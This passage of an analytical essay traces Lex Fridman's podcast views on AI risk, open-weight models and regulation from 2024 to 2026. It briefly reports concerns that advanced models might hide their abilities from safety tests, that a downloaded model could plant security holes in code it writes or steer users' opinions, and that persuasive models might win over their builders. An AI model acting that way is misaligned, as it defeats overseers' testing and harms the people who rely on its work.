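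As with GPT-4 in 2023, much of the learning Fridman wanted doesn't require published weights. Anthropic offered Claude's computer use to developers first, on a model it still controlled, and Amodei defended this with an argument close to Fridman's, that it is better to explore such an ability before the model is very capable. Open weights also let outsiders examine a model's internals and retrain it. That is valuable for research on deception, but it's a narrower benefit than the one Fridman claimed.

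### Control over minds

Soon after his remark about devil's advocacy, Fridman said he was "personally" concerned about harms that would come sooner than extinction. As people let AI assistants run more of their lives, governments or companies might come to control how they think. The assistants might also nudge everyone towards the same ideas, without anyone intending it, until creativity died out. He called this a "slow boiling".

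He had described a similar danger to LeCun in March, when he imagined a system so persuasive that a government could use it as a weapon, and asked whether it might be comparable to nuclear arms. LeCun said no, because everyone would have an AI assistant at least as smart as the attacker's, which would discard the propaganda as a spam filter discards junk mail. Fridman objected that with nuclear weapons it had mattered who got them first. LeCun replied that progress in AI would be continuous and that breakthroughs spread quickly, noting that other researchers had reproduced AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, within three months. Fridman took the opposite side from each guest on the nuclear comparison, arguing for it with LeCun and against it with Yampolskiy. The two positions are compatible, because he spoke to Yampolskiy only about current systems. He expressed the same fear of manipulation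 to both, and a version of it to Amodei, suggesting that persuasive models might win over the engineers who build them.

"I'm more afraid of humans than AI systems," Fridman told Yampolskiy near the end of their conversation. He said that most people want to do good but all are capable of evil, and that AGI would test them by giving them absolute power. This fits with the trust in people he had expressed to LeCun, provided nobody gets too much power, and it's a good reason to want many people to have AI.

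Waiting for a dramatic demonstration of danger before regulating is a poor way to handle a slow change in how people think. Such a change produces no accident and no obvious day to act, and the people who would have to notice it are the ones whose opinions have shifted. Open models could help by giving people assistants that no single company controls, as LeCun hoped. But a government that wanted to manipulate its own citizens would have the same access to them, and no developer could cut it off.

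### Pausing and SB 1047

Fridman did not take a position on a pause in 2024. He told Yampolskiy it was "a possibility" that safety would prove so difficult that it required a complete halt, though he thought companies should normally want to build safe systems. He then asked whether Yampolskiy favoured pausing for six months, as the pause letter proposed, or completely. Like Tegmark, Yampolskiy wanted a condition instead of a date, with developers stopping until they can explain, predict and control what they build. He believes that is impossible, which would make the pause a permanent ban.

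Fridman asked whether anyone could write such conditions down precisely, since "safe" and "good" are vague. Yampolskiy listed the abilities he would want, including verification and unambiguous communication with the system, but admitted that research on them can backfire. If a model could turn its own weights into readable code, for instance, it could improve itself more easily. Fridman pointed out that people could also correct it more easily.

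When Fridman suggested that Yampolskiy thought a pause was impossible, Yampolskiy said that a ban in one country leaves others free to continue, and that if training needed only a desktop computer, no law could control it. He called limits on the size of training runs "security theater". Fridman asked whether government regulation was theater too. Yampolskiy answered that much of it was unenforceable, but that he strongly supported it because red tape diverts money from computing to lawyers.

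Amodei, interviewed in November, wanted regulation for better reasons. Fridman asked him about SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in September. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and to be able to shut a model down, which alarmed supporters of open release because nobody can switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Amodei said the original version was clumsy in places but Anthropic felt fairly positive about the final one. He dismissed the claim that it would damage open source as mostly nonsense. Voluntary promises were not enough, he said, because it doesn't help if three companies out of five are careful and the other two are not. But he said badly designed rules would turn everyone against regulation, so the rules had to be "surgical". After asking his question, Fridman only repeated that word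 approvingly. In March he had told Altman that he was worried about AI becoming a party-political issue, and Amodei now said the fight over the bill had become too polarised for reasonable people on both sides to sit down together.

Amodei also described a way to act before anyone gets hurt. Under Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, the company tests each new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or doing AI research on its own. If a model crosses a threshold, the company applies stricter security and safeguards. Like Fridman, Amodei didn't want heavy burdens on models that are plainly harmless. But his policy relies on test results, with a safety margin, and the company can run the tests before releasing the model. The tests may miss something, and Amodei expected that more advanced models might hide their abilities. Fridman asked when models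 would reach the next thresholds and how hard the response would be, but he didn't raise the argument for waiting that he had put to Yampolskiy.

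## 2025 and 2026: Chinese open-weight models, AI-aided attacks and new laws

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Two weeks later Fridman released a five-hour conversation about it with Dylan Patel, who runs the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, and Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. In his introduction, in *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*, he said that R1 matched OpenAI's new o3-mini on benchmarks and cost less, and that DeepSeek, unlike OpenAI, had published its model's weights. He preferred o3-mini in his own use, but he thought people would still remember the "DeepSeek moment" as pivotal in five years.

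### A frontier model with almost no conditions

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that lets anyone use the model for any purpose, including commercially, and train other models on its output. Meta's Llama licence forbade some uses and required developers who built on the model to include "Llama" in their own models' names. Lambert called R1 "a major reset" because earlier open models had either trailed the best models or had awkward licence terms.

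Until then, Americans had mostly argued about what American companies should publish. Lambert said R1 made it much easier to see that if those companies stopped publishing, somebody in another country would continue. DeepSeek had given a training cost of about $5 million, and Lambert pointed out that many organisations could afford a hundred times that. Patel warned that DeepSeek's published figures covered only the first stage of training for the underlying model and left out research and experiments. But Lambert's point allows for large additional costs, since he was considering budgets a hundred times the published figure.

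R1 also weakened one argument for the wait-for-evidence view, which was that any danger would appear in closed models well before open ones caught up. DeepSeek published R1 about four months after OpenAI first released a reasoning model. That is enough time for a company to test a new ability, but hardly enough for a legislature to respond to it.

### "The good guys" and a lower bar for safety

Fridman said DeepSeek had disclosed its weights but not its code, and probably not its data. He concluded that for the open source movement, "these are the good guys", and added that DeepSeek was putting pressure on Meta and OpenAI to be more open. Near the end, Lambert said he didn't trust people who promise to make AI good on everybody's behalf, and wanted more people to have a say. Fridman answered that openness helps, and that AI should be "as accessible as possible, as open as possible". Lambert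 already agreed with him but was more careful, saying openness would not always be the answer.

Fridman also read out a remark Zuckerberg had made to investors, that there would be a global open-source standard and that it was important for it to be an American one. Fridman's only comment was "So yeah, open-sourcing." Without the quotation marks, the remark is easy to mistake for his own call for American dominance.

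Fridman's own comments on the rivalry with China were more worried than partisan. He thought the DeepSeek moment might be the start of a cold war, and asked whether American limits on chip exports could push China into military action against Taiwan. He explained the case for those limits, that a democracy should be the first to have the military advantage of very powerful AI, but attributed the argument to Amodei.

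He also rejected the common fear that Chinese models themselves take users' data. Only whoever hosts a model can do that, he said, so an American company can run DeepSeek's weights without sending anything to China. But he called hidden back doors "an actual concern". Patel agreed that a downloaded model doesn't send data back, but said it might put a security hole in software it writes or steer its users' opinions. He mentioned a back door in Linux that came to light because somebody wondered why a program took half a second to load. Programmers could then read the code and find the cause, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. This weakens Zuckerberg's 2023 argument that open models become safer because more people inspect them.

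Patel said Anthropic had held models back for months, while DeepSeek's attitude was simply to ship. Fridman replied that "the bar for safety is probably lowered a bit because of DeepSeek" and expected American companies to feel the pressure. He compared this to the space race, in which he thought the Soviets had put a man in space first by accepting more risk. A cheap closed model would have had some of the same effect, so his complaint is partly about competition. Still, in the same conversation he praised DeepSeek for its openness and blamed it for weaker safety, and he didn't try to reconcile the two. A race also conflicts with his 2024 plan, because it shortens the time the plan needs for studying models while they are weak.

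### A ten per cent chance of doom

In June 2025 Fridman told Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, "I would say my p(doom) is about 10%," a figure he had not given Yampolskiy the year before (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*).

Pichai thought the underlying risk was high but was still optimistic. He argued that if P(doom) is really high, all of humanity will at some point want to bring it down, and people who agree on a goal can achieve almost anything. Fridman called this "really well put" and said that people do come together as a threat becomes more concrete. In 2024 he had expressed the same faith in a late response, which depends on the danger becoming visible in time.

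Fridman then said that people should also consider the probability of doom without AI. He believes AI may well save civilisation from other threats by making people smarter and kinder and easing the scarcity that leads to wars. That explains how he can put the risk at one in ten and still want AI built. The argument is a weaker reply to someone who wants a pause, because a pause would only delay AI. To answer that person, Fridman would have needed to compare building AI soon with building it later, after more work on safety, and he didn't.

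Fridman spoke to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in July. Hassabis refused to give a P(doom), since a number would imply precision nobody has, but he called the risk "definitely non-zero" and wanted ten times as much research on it. When Fridman asked whether he worried more about people abusing AI or about AI itself, Hassabis thought both were equally important. He strongly favours open source, and DeepMind had given away scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But he had not heard a clear way to keep powerful systems from criminals and rogue states while letting everyone else build on them.

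In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, Fridman said he tends to worry more about the humans. Part of the problem, for him, was "how do you not put destructive technology in the hands of bad actors". This is the main objection to open release, and he raised it as a concern of his own. He didn't apply it to open models, though, and turned to how the world might have fewer bad actors. A few minutes earlier, he had said he hoped more people would migrate between China and the West, so that "warmongers" could not divide them. Hassabis thought China and the United States might need to agree on some basic standards. After R1, anybody who wants limits on open weights clearly needs such an agreement, since one country can no longer impose them alone.

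Fridman was no more confident in politicians than he had been in 2024. He told Hassabis that politicians often get elected by fuelling division and that political systems also needed to improve quickly. He didn't say which rules a better government should make.

### What he said in 2026

Lambert returned on 1 February 2026 with Sebastian Raschka, who writes books on building language models. By then several Chinese companies were publishing strong models, while Meta was having doubts about openness. Lambert said the Chinese firms had a commercial reason to publish, because many American companies won't pay for a service run from China but will use weights they can host themselves.

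In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026*, Fridman gave "huge props" to Zuckerberg for saying that open source is important, and hoped that Meta would learn from its mistakes and publish again. Lambert, who was running a campaign for American open models, said that banning the release of open models would be effectively impossible unless the United States built its own version of China's internet firewall. He suggested a Manhattan Project to build open models, which he thought would not cost much. Fridman replied that fear for civilisation had driven the original project, and said, "It's harder to motivate that for open-source models." Lambert said there was no such risk. Fridman's remark was about what would persuade a government to pay, and it doesn't show that he thinks open models are harmless. Several questions shortly before this, including one about the White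 House's AI Action Plan, appear under Raschka's name but sound like Fridman's, so they are poor evidence for either man's views.

Later Fridman said that everything they had discussed could be used to destabilise civilisation, even with "relatively dumb AI applied at scale", and that the "doomer take" was important to consider "a little bit". In 2024 he had defended open release partly because the models at the time were too weak to do great harm. Now he thought fairly weak AI could do such harm if enough people used it, or if one person ran enough copies. Published weights make both easier. He ended by joking that humans would win a war against the machines with the help of open-source models, and apologised for being ridiculous.

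His later episodes that year do not appear to be about AI policy. He interviewed Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia in March, according to Lex Fridman Podcast, and the episodes from May to August listed on Summify's *Lex Fridman* are about video software, physics, Rome, the American Civil War and the fighter Khabib Nurmagomedov. Meanwhile, the debate about slowing AI development had revived. The show notes of Lambert's podcast, on radio.dk, list a July open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* and an essay by Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, whose second part is dated 30 November. Fridman's position on either is unknown.

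### Has AI done significant damage?

Fridman told Yampolskiy in 2024 that he had seen no example of an intelligent AI system causing significant damage. In the DeepSeek interview, he described a possible example in which swarms of programs find weaknesses in software and shut down power grids on an ordinary weekend, without anyone knowing why the power is out. He said two days without power across the United States would lead to murder and chaos.

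Nothing on that scale had happened by the end of November 2026, but attacks had increased. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Some attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, and others used illicitly resold access to models. The centre said these were familiar kinds of attack made faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

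By Fridman's own standard, misuse ought to count, because he had told Hassabis that people were what worried him, though he could reply that people did this damage and AI only helped. Whether the damage is "significant" is harder to settle. The centre's judgement supports his belief that people who face a danger find defences, since defences against these attacks already exist. But they don't help organisations that haven't adopted them, and attackers that cost little to run and never tire are more likely to find those organisations.

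The report also doesn't show that closed models are safe, because some attackers evidently got unauthorized access to them. But a company that discovers a resold account can at least close it.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to make its Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to attackers before publishing the weights on 4 November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, and that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot acted at the right time, since published weights can't be recalled, and it accepted a weaker product. This is some evidence against Fridman's fear that Chinese competition would only lower standards. But the published model still scored more than twice as high as the previous model, which scored 33%, and anyone who has the weights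 can try to train the missing knowledge back in.

Lambert had predicted the difficulty in 2025, when he said it was almost impossible to remove facts from a model because they are all over the internet. He and Fridman were discussing censorship, and Fridman said that removing facts had an "ominous dark feel". Fridman would have to overcome some of that discomfort to welcome what Moonshot did. Filtering is one of the few precautions that still partly work after a model is released.

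### Do current systems have agency?

The second premise, Fridman's 2024 claim that AI companies were building tools with no agency, has held up less well. He still doubted agents in February 2025. When Lambert gave the example of booking a trip, Fridman said his gut feeling was that "we're very far away" from being able to trust an AI system with that, and added that he could barely cope with airline websites himself. Patel expected agents to succeed first in software, where a computer can check the result.

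A year later Fridman was splitting his programming about equally between an editor with built-in AI and Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that he directed in plain English. On 12 February 2026 he released an interview with Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, an open-source framework for AI agents. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast, OpenClaw is the fastest-growing project in the history of GitHub, the main site where programmers share code.

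Raschka still thought that AI had no agency in the sense that matters, because a person has to tell it what to do. If agency means having goals of one's own, as Yampolskiy's pit bull does, Fridman's premise may still hold. But for the attacks that the British centre described, software only needs to be able to keep working towards a goal somebody else has set. If both the agent framework and the model are open, no company can switch the agent off.

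### Two state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Fridman's view of either law is unknown.

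Events have arguably followed the order Fridman described. Developers published increasingly capable models, people began to do visible harm with them, and a second large state is about to start enforcing rules. These rules also leave room for the experimentation he wanted, because they mainly require disclosure and don't require a company to get a licence before publishing weights. Incident reports could also supply the evidence he was waiting for, and a few hundred of them would help a legislature decide what to regulate.

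The dates favour the opposite reading. SB 53 took effect some eight months before the rise in attacks that the British centre reported, and New York's governor had signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, so lawmakers weren't responding to those attacks. They acted on expected harm, without the single dramatic event that was supposed to alert everyone, and asked companies to plan for catastrophes that had not occurred. This suggests that Fridman was too pessimistic about government's ability to regulate before a disaster, though the rules were modest.

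If a disaster happens, the stricter rules he expected may still follow. The new reporting duties will be most useful for models that companies run themselves, because those companies can see how people use those models. The developer of an open-weight model may learn of an attack only from the news.
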